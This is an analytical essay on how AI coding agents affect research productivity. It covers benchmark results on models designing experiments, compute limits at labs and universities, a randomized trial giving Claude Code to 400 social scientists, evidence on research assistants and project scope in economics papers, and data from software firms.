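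Final scores have improved more slowly. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared results regardless of processor time, they found that models' performance relative to the experts had doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Recent models have mainly become faster at matching a good expert's results. They also still make some mistakes that good experts avoid. For example, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

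When a model classified 540 of the AI models' submissions by novelty, it identified no component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had no such component either, and 72% of them combined published methods, so the tasks may not have called for invention.

One of the side experiments is relevant to the worry that researchers lose their understanding of a project when they stop writing the code. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when it only described experiments and 0.80 when it also wrote and ran them, a difference well within the noise. People may differ from models, but on well-defined tasks it seems possible to design good experiments from reports alone.

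TasteVal does not test the choice of research question, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves. They also gave each one a clear score. They estimate that a task took an average of 30 hours to design and implement. A researcher who prepared questions that thoroughly would get through about five in a 160-hour month, however fast agents answered them. Ordinary research questions probably take less time to prepare, because they need less protection against cheating than a benchmark does, but most also lack a ready-made score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

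The rules also barred the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, so TasteVal compares a model with an expert who does this work without AI. A researcher in 2026 would more likely be deciding how much of the design to leave to the model.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to measuring how well a model chooses research questions. It consists of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and experienced researchers rated. The model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. The score depends on the researchers' preferences, not on how the studies would turn out, so a model could score very well and still share all of the researchers' blind spots.

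The claim that research taste will stay scarce looks increasingly doubtful for designing experiments, but there is little evidence either way for choosing questions. If models keep improving mainly at design, a researcher will need less effort to answer each question but will still have to come up with new ones.

### The argument that compute is the next limit

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a blog post on METR's assessment, quotes one Anthropic researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code, and another who says people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. These second-hand remarks are the most direct evidence from inside the company that individuals try more things at once, though an idea that someone tries and then drops does not yet count as a research direction.

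The strictest version of the argument that compute is the next limit is the ceiling from the time budget, where extra labor adds nothing once the processors are full. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the post that Barlark summarizes, uses a gentler model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor here includes work by AI. If agents quadruple labor and compute stays the same, progress rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If compute quadruples too, progress also quadruples. More labor always helps in this model, perhaps because people short of compute can put more thought into each experiment, but with diminishing returns.

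METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more processors. If Anthropic increased research compute in step with the gain from AI, the formula splits the 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for compute. This is an inference about what Anthropic would sensibly have done, not a measurement of what it did. It also assumes that the unit price of compute stays the same as a company buys more. If the price rises, Anthropic would have bought less, and AI's share of the acceleration would be larger.

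METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the following twelve months, according to Barlark. Tadepalli thinks this is true only because Anthropic can keep adding processors. Both could be right about Anthropic, but a researcher without its money would run short of compute.

Such a researcher could choose experiments better. In the earlier example, 2,000 GPU-hours a month covered four projects of 500 hours each. If TasteVal's 2.3-fold efficiency applied to them, the same GPU-hours would cover about nine. The researcher had time for only six, so time would become the limit again. A researcher less efficient than the best experts would gain even more. But TasteVal's tasks each use one processor and give quick, clear scores, so the gain might be smaller on larger and messier projects.

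If a model can predict an experiment's result, researchers can save the whole cost of running it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. At the present rate of improvement, they would close 90% of the gap by October 2030, so any savings will probably come gradually.

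Smaller experiments also help. A full TasteVal run takes at most 40 GPU-hours, so 2,000 GPU-hours is enough for at least 50 runs. But the language model in the published example has only about 33.5 million parameters, and what works at that size may fail in a much larger model. A researcher interested in large models would still need a final run that uses much more compute.

Companies can also increase the budget. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure reached almost $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that presumably went to serving customers, so the total doesn't show how much more compute each researcher received.

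### Researchers at labs and at universities

Labs publish very little about how they divide compute among research projects. Anthropic disclosed that safety work received about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026, and about 12% of the compute used in research that AI carried out. It counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, so both shares are conservative. The 6% doesn't measure the number of safety projects, since it could have gone to a handful of large ones or hundreds of small ones.

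No published figure from Anthropic shows even roughly how many separate lines of work each researcher has running, but logs like those proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) could. The paper proposes that companies log the GPU-hours of every workload so that a slowdown in AI development can be verified, and its sample log also records the user and the type of work.

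The same agents probably help a lab researcher more than an academic. In Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain in labor quadruples progress at a lab that also quadruples its compute, but only about doubles it at a university whose compute stays the same. Limited compute is a realistic worry for universities, since most academics in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues could use only a few GPUs. According to Epoch AI, the leading labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but university groups have to compete with other companies for the rest. Epoch AI also expects that the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years.

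The gap is narrower for small experiments. At $282 a run, an academic with $10,000 could pay for agents to work on 35 questions the size of TasteVal's, provided somebody had prepared the questions. A lab researcher could test the most promising answers on a large model, if the lab thought they justified the processor time. The academic usually could not, so they might start nearly as many directions as the lab researcher but would do better to favor questions that a small experiment can settle.

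## A randomized trial of coding agents with 400 social scientists

Anthropic's figures about its own staff have no comparison group, so nobody can tell what the same people would have done without Claude. In March 2026, Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers started a randomized trial in which they gave 400 university social scientists free access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. According to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), the researchers with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not post or submit significantly more papers.

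Quantitative social science is a useful comparison with machine learning because its execution also happens on computers but rarely needs much computing power. Researchers clean data, write statistical code and run robustness checks, which repeat an analysis under different assumptions to see whether the result holds. Rainey (2026), in *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, looked through several archives of political science code and found that a typical project has one to six scripts and 500 to 2,500 lines. An ordinary laptop can usually run that, so a shortage of compute is unlikely to explain the trial's results.

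### How the trial worked

In their recruitment notice, Lyttelton and Wilmers invited researchers ranging from third-year doctoral students to full professors. Each had to work with quantitative data and share an empirical paper from the previous six months. The team recruited 1,208 people at universities in the United States and Canada, as 송 reports in *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (2026). The team separately followed the 248 recruits who already used coding agents.

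The team randomized the other 960. The 400 in the treatment group received a tutorial and two months of Claude Max (worth about $200), a subscription that includes Claude Code. The 560 in the control group got gift cards for answering the later surveys.

The team assigned whole departments rather than individuals to each group, so that people in the control group would be less likely to pick up the tool from a colleague. Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft and found that first use of such agents spread mainly through social networks. The drawback of assigning by department is that people in one department tend to resemble each other, so 960 researchers in shared departments provide less information than 960 unrelated ones would.

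Participants described their work in surveys at the start, after three months and after six months. 82% of the treatment group and 79% of the control group answered the last survey, so dropouts probably did not distort the comparison much. The team registered its outcomes and statistical models in advance, which kept it from choosing whichever measure looked best afterwards.

Anthropic makes the tool, supplied the accounts and published the results. Massenkoff works at Anthropic, and Wilmers took a paid position there during the study while on leave from MIT. According to 송, MIT's business school paid for the research and Anthropic contributed only the accounts and the AI use needed for the analysis. But the recruitment notice had named the Gates Foundation and Anthropic as funders. These ties are less worrying because the trial did not find a large gain in papers.

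### More projects, but not clearly more papers

The treatment group used AI more than the control group in the middle stages of a project. Judging by the recent papers that participants shared, 34% of the treatment group had used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. For analysis the figures were 42% and 35%, and for robustness checks 39% and 28%. The groups hardly differed in whether they used AI to come up with ideas or design studies. The offer mostly changed execution, so the trial is a fairly direct test of the effects of easier execution.

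The 14% increase is adjusted for the researchers' characteristics and earlier output. In the survey the team ran before the trial, people who used coding agents had started about a quarter of a project more than others over six months, or about 10% more, which implies that the others had started about two and a half. On that basis, a 14% increase is about 0.35 projects per researcher, or one extra project for every three people who received the offer. This estimate relies on rounded figures, but it is far below the tripling in the time budget.

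Participants counted their own projects, and they knew whether they had received Claude Code. Someone who has an agent explore a dataset for an afternoon might call that a project, whereas a year earlier they would only have written the idea down. Some of the increase could therefore reflect a looser definition of a project. The count also doesn't measure whether anyone took up a new research direction.

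The team counted papers by adding up working papers (which researchers post publicly before peer review), journal submissions and resubmissions. The total was 3.5% higher in the treatment group, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4% to +14.5%. That estimate is a quarter of the 14% increase in projects, but the interval is wide enough that papers may have fallen or may have risen in the same proportion as projects.

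According to *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 graded the papers on six dimensions of quality. The treatment group's papers scored only 0.02 standard deviations higher. The model also estimated how much effort a capable team would have needed to produce each paper with pre-2023 tools, a rough measure of project size. That estimate was 0.05 standard deviations higher for the treatment group, and neither difference was statistically significant. A grader made by Anthropic might favor papers that Claude helped to produce, but that bias would exaggerate a gain, so it would not explain the lack of a significant one.

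### What an offer of access measures

The team randomized an offer, which people were free to ignore. After six months, 46% of the treatment group used coding agents regularly, and 27% of the control group had started doing so on their own. The trial was therefore comparing two groups that both included many agent users. After the free months, 31% of the treatment group paid for Claude Max, compared with 14% of the control group. Agents were also spreading quickly outside the trial. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

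Comparing the complete groups is still the right choice, because chance alone decided who was in which. If the team had compared only the people who used Claude Code with those who did not, the differences between keen and reluctant researchers would have come back in. The cost is that the comparison probably understates what an agent does for someone who uses it. If the offer affected project starts only by getting more people to use agents, then

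effect of the offer = effect of use × difference in use between the groups

Dividing the offer's 14% effect by the 19-percentage-point difference in use implies that use had an effect of about 74%, which is hard to believe. A likely reason is that the difference in use was larger during the free months, when more of the treatment group presumably tried the tool, than at six months. If the difference averaged 40 points over the whole period, the effect of use would be 35%, and the interval for papers would widen to between −16% and +36%. The effect of agents on the papers of people who use them is therefore even more uncertain than the offer's average effect on papers.

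Even this larger effect applies only to people who use an agent if given one but would not have done so otherwise. It leaves out the enthusiasts who had started before March, who may have had the most to gain. In METR's trial with software developers, people increasingly declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably lowered the estimated speedup (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers asked nobody to give up a tool, so they could keep their volunteers, but their control group was adopting agents too.

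### Why the extra projects had not become papers

Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper. If a project usually takes a year from the first idea to a draft ready to post, the count of papers would include none of the extra projects and would measure only whether agents had sped up work already under way in March. A year is a guess, but even the machine-learning projects that Hao and colleagues surveyed typically took months, and social scientists often have to wait for data as well. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla, 2026), a registered trial of another AI research tool, will track papers over 24 months.

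Delay must explain part of the gap between projects and papers, but probably not all of it, because older projects needed coding too. Researchers revising a paper for a journal often have to add robustness checks, and the treatment group used AI more for those. Faster coding should have brought some resubmissions forward into the six months. The 3.5% may reflect this, but the effect was too small for the trial to detect.

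The researchers' answers suggest that getting data and writing limit their work more than coding does. Among those who did not use coding agents, 56% said that getting data was a moderate or large constraint, 49% said the same of writing, and 34% said the same of data cleaning and coding. In the treatment group, 55% reported that coding had become faster or easier, but just 6% said they had more time to think or write. Writing is a better explanation than data for why projects start but do not finish. Researchers usually need data before they can do much coding, so a shortage of data should also reduce the number of projects they start, unless they count a project as started while they are still looking for a dataset.

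The share of time scientists spend on data analysis also suggests a modest effect. Anthropic estimated this share at 27.6%, although data analysis accounted for 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions in its study (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, 2026). If an agent did all of the analysis and nothing else changed, a researcher could finish at most about 1.38 times as many projects (1 / (1 − 0.276)). If it halved the time for analysis, the gain would be 16%. These figures are only a rough guide to what social scientists could gain, because they cover many sciences and coding involves more than analysis.

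Checking agents' code takes up some of the time they save. In *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?*, Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026) describe giving agents the coding test their World Bank team uses to hire research assistants. The agents scored between 77% and 81%, but their code was complex and the reasons for their analytical decisions were unclear. A social scientist has to defend those decisions in the paper, and working them out from someone else's code can be slow, as programmers who review agents' code have also found.

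Some of the bottleneck may come from how people use the tool. Claude can look for datasets and draft text as well as write code, but the paper on the trial suggests that a command-line interface leads people to ask for code and not to think of asking for a draft of the discussion section. The trial did not test this explanation. It fits the survey from before the trial, in which only about a third of the researchers who used AI had ever had it draft prose, although some may have preferred to do their own writing. If the explanation is right, the limit on finished papers could ease as people learn to hand over other parts of the work.

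Among treated researchers who had spent more time on coding than on writing before the trial, paper output rose by 23.6%. This also supports the idea that agents help people whose work depends on coding. The team had not planned this analysis, and dividing a sample in enough ways will eventually produce a group with a large effect. Still, we would expect this pattern if execution limits some researchers and writing limits others.

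Researchers may also abandon many of the extra projects. Someone who expects three weeks of coding will think hard about whether an idea is worth the time. With an agent, that person can look at the data first, so more weak ideas get started and more projects fail. The number of papers would then never catch up with the number of projects. That could still be good if the papers get better, as Raffel hopes they will in machine learning. The grades showed no sign of improvement after six months, but most of the graded papers probably came from projects that began before the trial.

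Over a longer period, a bottleneck is hard to distinguish from abandonment. If a researcher starts 0.35 more projects every six months but finishes no more than before, they will have 3.5 more unfinished projects after five years. Most people would drop some of them long before then, or stop starting new ones. Delay is probably the main reason so little showed up in the first six months, but the time needed for writing and checking will probably determine how many of the extra projects become papers.

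The team could test this by asking the researchers in 2027 which of their projects had led to a paper, which were still open and which they had dropped. But the comparison will weaken as more of the control group adopts agents, and after a year or two it may mostly measure the benefit of starting a few months earlier.

### Who uses coding agents

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) describes a survey of 1,260 respondents from before the trial. In February and March 2026, 81% of them had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share using one that often was 39% among economists and 25% among political scientists, compared with 6% in public health and communication and 4% in education.

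Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. Part of this difference may exist because junior researchers write more of the code. A professor whose students use agents can benefit without using one, and a survey of individuals does not measure that benefit.

People with typically male names used agents at more than twice the rate of people with typically female names. The gap remained when Anthropic compared people in the same discipline and at the same career stage. It was slightly larger among those who had already tried AI for research, so a difference in who has tried AI does not fully explain it. Researchers at 25 top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents. All these gaps were wider than the corresponding gaps in general AI use.

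By early October, regular use had doubled to 40% among researchers who had not received the trial's offer. The survey question covered only command-line agents, so it missed anyone who used an agent through a desktop application. The respondents had also volunteered for a study that offered free accounts, so they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Use among all social scientists could therefore have been higher or lower than these figures.

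Money does not seem to be the main obstacle to regular use. Offering people a free account and a tutorial raised regular use by 19 points, so cost or unfamiliarity had kept some of them away. But more than half of those offered both were not regular users six months later. At Microsoft, Savelieva found that whether engineers kept using agents depended more on how much they coded than on who they were. If the same is true of social scientists, many of those who stopped may not have had enough coding to do. Researchers whose work already involves a lot of code would then take on most of the extra projects. In March, agent users were disproportionately economists, men and researchers at top universities.

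### Why users look so much more productive

Comparing researchers who use agents with those who do not makes agents look much more beneficial than the trial does. The survey and the trial together allow three comparisons.

| Comparison | Projects started | Papers | Quality grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: agent users and other researchers | about 10% more | 75% more working papers posted | not graded |
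| Trial: existing users and control group | 24% more | 27% more posted or submitted | 0.28 standard deviations higher |
| Trial: treatment group and control group | 14% more | 3.5% more posted or submitted | 0.02 standard deviations higher |

The difference between users and non-users combines the effect of the tool with selection bias, which is the difference that would have existed without the tool. Early adopters may be more ambitious, have better data or work on questions that are easier to answer. Anthropic adjusted the survey comparison for discipline and career stage, but adjusting for ambition would require measuring it. The trial randomized who received the offer, so on average the treatment and control groups were equally ambitious at the start.

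Timing is another reason to suspect selection in the survey. Agent users' 75% lead in working papers, about half a paper per person, covers the six months before they responded. Much of the discussion of Claude Code began only in late December 2025. Anyone who started using an agent in January had used it for perhaps two of those six months, and it could not have helped with a paper posted in October. The survey also doesn't match the trial, where access to an agent increased the number of projects started more than the number of papers. Agent users in the survey were only slightly ahead in projects but far ahead in working papers, and they had not submitted more papers to journals. People who were already productive and like to post drafts early would produce this pattern without any help from AI.

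Selection may not explain the whole difference between 27% and 3.5% in the trial, though. Nearly all the existing users presumably used agents throughout, while the offer raised use by only some 19 points by the end. If using agents increased papers by 18%, the offer would produce an increase of about 3.5%. An effect of that size is well within the trial's margin of error. Existing users had also had longer to learn, and they used AI across all stages of research, while the treatment group's additional use was mostly for coding, data work and revisions. The existing users' results may reflect their practice with agents, or only how productive they would have been anyway. Of the existing users, 70% answered the last survey, a lower share than in either randomized group, and those with papers to report may have been the most likely to reply.

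## Research assistants and project size in economics working papers

The time budget treated all projects as equally large, but a researcher who saves three weeks of coding on a paper can spend them on the same paper. The student with the sparse-attention idea could test it on ten kinds of document instead of two and still write one paper. An economist could add data from a second country, or run forty versions of a regression and report them all in an appendix. Each project would then be broader, and the researcher might not have more of them.

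In *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie (2026) looks for this effect in economics, where working papers often thank the research assistants who cleaned the data and wrote the code.

### A model of project size

In Fourie's model, a team of *n* authors chooses the scope *x* of its project, meaning how many datasets, analyses and checks it includes. The team picks the scope that maximizes

U = B log(1 + x) − c x − j x² / (2n) − fixed costs

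The first term is the project's benefit, which uses a natural logarithm because each addition is worth less than the one before. Execution costs *c* per unit of scope, and AI lowers *c*. Judgement costs rise with the square of scope, but the authors share them. The fixed costs cover writing and coordination.

The team should widen the project until a little more scope adds as much cost as benefit, which happens when

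B / (1 + x) = c + j x / n

The table shows the result for one author, with B = 10 and j = 1.

| Execution cost per unit (*c*) | Chosen scope (*x*) | Total execution (*c x*) | Total judgement (*x²*/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | under 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 3.6 |

Cutting the execution cost from 4 to 1 more than doubles the scope. Cutting it further to zero adds only another half unit, because judgement is by then the larger cost. At an execution cost of 1, adding a second author would increase the scope by more than that, to 3.0, if the benefit stayed the same and coordination cost nothing. Halving the cost of judgement would have the same effect as adding the second author.

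If assistants do all the execution, the third column also gives their hours. These rise from 1.7 to 4.0 when execution falls from 8 to 4 hours per unit of scope, because the project grows nearly fivefold. They then drop to 2.2 when execution falls to 1 hour per unit, even though scope doubles again. So faster execution can either raise or lower assistants' hours, even when the project grows.

The model also helps compare doing more projects with widening each one. Execution and judgement together total 4.5 both when *c* is 4 and when it is 1, though the exact match is a coincidence. If that total is all the author's own time and fixed costs are small, the author finishes as many projects as before, each more than twice as wide. If the author instead kept the scope at 1, each project would take 1.5, so three would fit in the time of one wider project. Together, the three would bring a benefit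 of 20.8, compared with 11.5 for the wider project. Widening is therefore the better use of time only if the author has no other question nearly as good, or if each additional paper has high fixed costs.

Making papers easier to write has a different effect, because it lowers a fixed cost. It makes more projects worthwhile but doesn't change their size. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) found in *Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance?* that social scientists who adopted generative AI published more papers than matched colleagues. ProMarket's *GenAI Is Already Boosting Scientific Output. We Should Embrace It* (2026), an article on the same research, describes academic publishing as a market with high fixed costs and reports larger gains for early-career researchers and authors in non-English-speaking countries. Studies of this kind can exaggerate the effect if they date adoption from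 the first paper that sounds like AI, because prolific authors produce such a paper sooner. Fourie avoids adoption dates for this reason.

### Papers with and without AI by the same economist

Fourie assembled 56,585 records from 24 series of working papers, dated from January 2015 to October 2026. The series include the economics section of arXiv and papers from universities, central banks and research networks such as the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Fourie used language models to search the papers for acknowledgements of research assistants and for statements that the authors had used AI. About four in five of the statements that could be classified reported using AI for coding, data work, analysis or similar tasks. Most of the rest reported using it only for drafting, editing or translation.

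Fourie compared papers by the same economist, adjusting for field, series and date. Comparing different economists would be misleading, because those with large grants may both hire more assistants and use more AI. The comparison for research assistants covers 7,243 papers issued since January 2023, of which 468 disclosed AI use.

Papers that disclosed AI use named 0.548 more research assistants than other papers by the same economist, a difference equal to two thirds of the 0.83 average for papers without a disclosure. They were also about a tenth (5.3 pages) longer, with roughly 70% of the extra length in appendices. Both differences remained statistically significant after a correction for testing twenty relationships.

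Papers whose authors used AI for coding, data work or analysis named 0.679 more assistants and ran almost seven pages longer, with five of those pages in the appendix. Papers were barely longer and named no more assistants when AI had only helped with the writing. The model predicts this difference, since only cheaper execution changes a project's scope. The difference also counts against the idea that some authors simply report everything, because those who disclose AI editing would then name more assistants too.

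Economists did not seem to be replacing coauthors with AI either. Papers that disclosed AI use were about as likely to have a single author as the same economist's other papers, although solo-authored papers have become more common on arXiv.

### Other explanations for the difference

An economist probably needs more assistants and more AI for an ambitious project, and may use neither for a short note. Papers that used more AI would then tend to have more assistants even if AI had no effect on scope. Comparing papers by the same person does not remove this problem, because one person's projects can differ in ambition. The model describes how one project changes when execution gets cheaper, whereas Fourie's data come from different projects.

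Many authors who use AI also never mention it. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, detected AI writing in 29% of the science and engineering dissertations filed in the United States in 2026, but fewer than 5% of dissertations disclosed any AI use. If economists are similar, the papers without a disclosure include many that used AI. If authors left out disclosures at random, the measured difference between papers with and without one would be too small. But authors may be more willing to mention AI on papers where they can also thank a team.

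The size of the assistant estimate depends on several choices:

| Change to the comparison | Additional named assistants |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| Adjust for the length of the acknowledgements | 0.47 |
| Leave out papers that name more than eight assistants | 0.32 |
| Leave out NBER | 0.44 |
| Leave out arXiv | 0.73 |
| Use only papers with independently dated versions | 0.33, not statistically significant |

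Fourie calculates that the information about disclosure in the 24 series is so concentrated that it is equivalent to only about 3.3 equally informative series. A change in reporting habits in one large series could therefore affect the result. The extra length is less sensitive and stays between 4.8 and 6.0 pages whichever series is left out, although it also shrinks in the small sample of independently dated papers.

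Extra pages are an imperfect measure of scope, though, because an appendix can grow when researchers learn something new or when another robustness table takes no effort to add. Fourie also counted eight documented features of each study, such as original data collection and formal theory, and papers that disclosed AI use did not have significantly more of them after the same correction. *On the Carbon Footprint of Economic Research* (2026), an experiment with AI-written code, found that easy iteration encourages experimentation but can also lead to redundant runs when the researcher sets no clear limits.

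### Do papers still credit assistants?

In the institutional series, the share of papers crediting at least one research assistant stayed between 27% and 32% in every half-year from 2022 to 2026, while the share disclosing AI use rose from zero to 17%. If agents were simply replacing assistants, the share crediting assistants should have fallen. Across all sources, that share fell from 28% to 21%, but arXiv papers rarely credit assistants, and arXiv's share of the sample roughly tripled.

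Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, examined 11,718 NBER papers issued since 2018 and found that the share thanking a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT's release to 37% after. Authors who published in both periods thanked assistants three to five percentage points less often after the release. The fall is modest and, outside NBER's methods series, is not concentrated where authors disclose AI use, so AI may not have caused it. In the methods series, only 2 of 28 papers in 2026 thanked an assistant and 8 disclosed AI use, but Wallsten picked out this small group after looking at every program.

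The two studies disagree less than they seem to. By Fourie's count, the NBER share was 41% in early 2022, 32% in early 2026 and 41% again from July to October, so the trend depends heavily on the dates chosen. Working papers also appear long after much of the work is done, so many of the 2026 papers must have begun before coding agents were common, when AI was a less direct substitute for assistants. In 2023 the economist Korinek saw AI as most useful for "micro tasks" that were often too small to give to an assistant.

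The number of credits can stay steady while employment changes, because an assistant earns one credit for each paper, whether a paper takes the whole year or a third of it. Annual credits per paper rose from 0.98 in 2022 to 1.11 in 2025, but acknowledgements do not show whether economists hired more people or spread the same people over more papers. None of these figures measures hours, which in the model can fall while projects grow.

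### Economists with and without assistants

AI may help researchers without assistants the most. According to Fourie's account, Jiang and Wang (2026) found in *Equalizing or Polarizing?* that generative AI narrowed the productivity gap between economists with and without research assistants. Those without assistants increased the share of their work that appeared in top journals.

This is compatible with the finding that AI and assistants go together. Suppose execution costs 4 per unit of scope for an economist without assistants and 2 for one with them. In the model, they choose scopes of 1.0 and 1.7. If AI cuts both costs by three quarters, the scopes rise to 2.2 and 2.4. Both economists run wider projects, but the gap between them shrinks from 0.7 to under 0.3 because judgement now limits them both.

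An economist without a grant can therefore use an agent for help that used to require hiring someone, and could start projects that were previously out of reach. An economist who already had assistants could start most of those projects anyway, and has more reason to use an agent to expand projects already under way. The evidence is consistent with this difference but does not establish it. Jiang and Wang's result is about publication in good journals, not the number of questions a researcher pursues, and the trial of Claude Code found more project starts but no significant increase in the estimated effort behind each paper.

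### What happens to the apprenticeship

Research assistants also do this work to learn how to do research. *Predoc in Economics and AI 2026* (2026) advertises positions with economists at Yale, Columbia and ETH Zurich. The positions pay about $63,000 a year for one to three years, and assistants take part in every stage of research. Previous assistants went on to doctoral programs at universities such as Princeton. A year of Claude Max costs about $1,200 at the price in the trial, so a professor who cared only about getting regressions run would find it hard to justify hiring an assistant.

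In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model how AI affects the training of junior workers. Juniors usually cannot pay for their training, so in exchange they do routine work for less than it is worth. When AI does that work, they have less to offer. But AI may also make a fully trained person much more productive, which gives the senior more to teach and the junior more to contribute later.

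The outcome depends on a ratio between the output of a fully trained person and that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the senior as it was before AI. A simplified calculation shows where this number comes from. Suppose a trainee works unpaid and can leave at any time. To make staying worthwhile, the senior has to raise the trainee's output at the interest rate *r*, from a starting level *y* to the fully trained level *Y*. The senior's discounted gain is then

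gain = y × log(Y / y) / r

The senior gains little if the trainee starts at a low level and produces little, or starts at a high level and soon finishes training. The gain is largest when *Y*/*y* equals *e*, about 2.7. If AI can do more than a trainee at that starting level, the senior has to start the trainee at a higher one, which shortens the training. The senior loses only about 6% of the maximum gain at a ratio of 2, but 59% at 1.2. Training that was barely worthwhile would stop well before the ratio fell that far.

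In economics the starting level has clearly risen. Garicano, in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, lists writing Python scripts to clean data among the tasks that AI can do with minimal oversight, and new assistants have long done this work. It is harder to tell whether the fully trained level has risen as much. The theory also assumes that the senior wants to profit from the trainee, but grants often pay for academic assistants and some professors enjoy teaching.

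Evidence on whether generative AI reduces junior hiring is mixed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of 62 million workers in which firms that adopted generative AI employed fewer juniors, mainly because they hired more slowly, while senior employment kept growing. But *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists studies that found no distinct fall in junior hiring after language models arrived, and one in which the apparent effect became much weaker once the researchers accounted for remote work. Economics departments that answered a survey by the American Economic Association (2025) expected to hire 0.52 assistant professors each in 2025–26, down from 0.81 two years earlier, but the survey does not connect the decline to AI.

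Gross and colleagues found that doctoral graduates whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely than others in the same program and year to enter academic research, and more likely to enter industry. AI may have weakened their training, but students who had already decided to leave academia also had less reason to write every chapter themselves.

Researchers disagree about whether students need the routine work at all. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) argues that coding has distracted students from physics, and that they could spend the time developing physical intuition and learning when to trust a result. *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026) expects professors to lose any incentive to spend time on novices. The first paper's proposal is attractive, but it depends on professors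 teaching students whose labor they no longer need.

It also relies on students learning judgement by checking an agent's work, which Fourie suspects may not replace what they learn by writing the code. If so, the harm to research would appear years later, as a shortage of coauthors who can share the judgement. In the model, adding a second author who can share it widens a project from 2.2 to 3.0, which is more than free execution can do.

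## Software firms where code grew faster than finished work

A working paper records only the end of a project, so Fourie could not see which analyses an economist had started and dropped. Software developers leave a record at almost every stage, and they use the same coding agents as researchers. Most keep their work on sites such as GitHub, which log every change. A developer saves a small set of changes as a commit, then bundles commits into a pull request for colleagues to review before the code joins the main program. Many companies also list the tasks they want done in a tracker such as Jira. Economists can therefore measure how much of a gain in coding reaches each later stage.

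A researcher may, however, get more finished papers out of an agent than a firm gets finished features, with less assurance that they are right. Most firms want a colleague to approve code before it goes into the product, whereas a researcher can post a paper that nobody else has checked. A researcher may also learn what to try next from a failed experiment, while code that never ships is mostly wasted. But a plausible wrong number in a study can go unnoticed for years, whereas users complain when software breaks.

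### More code and longer reviews

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The August version of the paper covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilots took longer at some of them. Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted the tools with changes over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted them. This design, called staggered difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without adoption.

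After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code per worker rose by about 30%, pull requests by 23% and commits by 20%. The number of Jira issues resolved did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether issues had become larger, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each would take an engineer, and found that the average predicted time did not change. The trial with social scientists also found no clear rise in papers, but delay is less likely to explain the result at the software firms, because a Jira issue usually takes far less time than a paper.

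Much of the extra code was held up in review. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news article, reports a 49% increase in review times and nearly twice as many requests for revision. In one of the study's interviews, a junior engineer described a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes and could look at the junior's work about once a week. A doctoral student who gets an hour a week with an adviser is in much the same position, however many agents the student runs.

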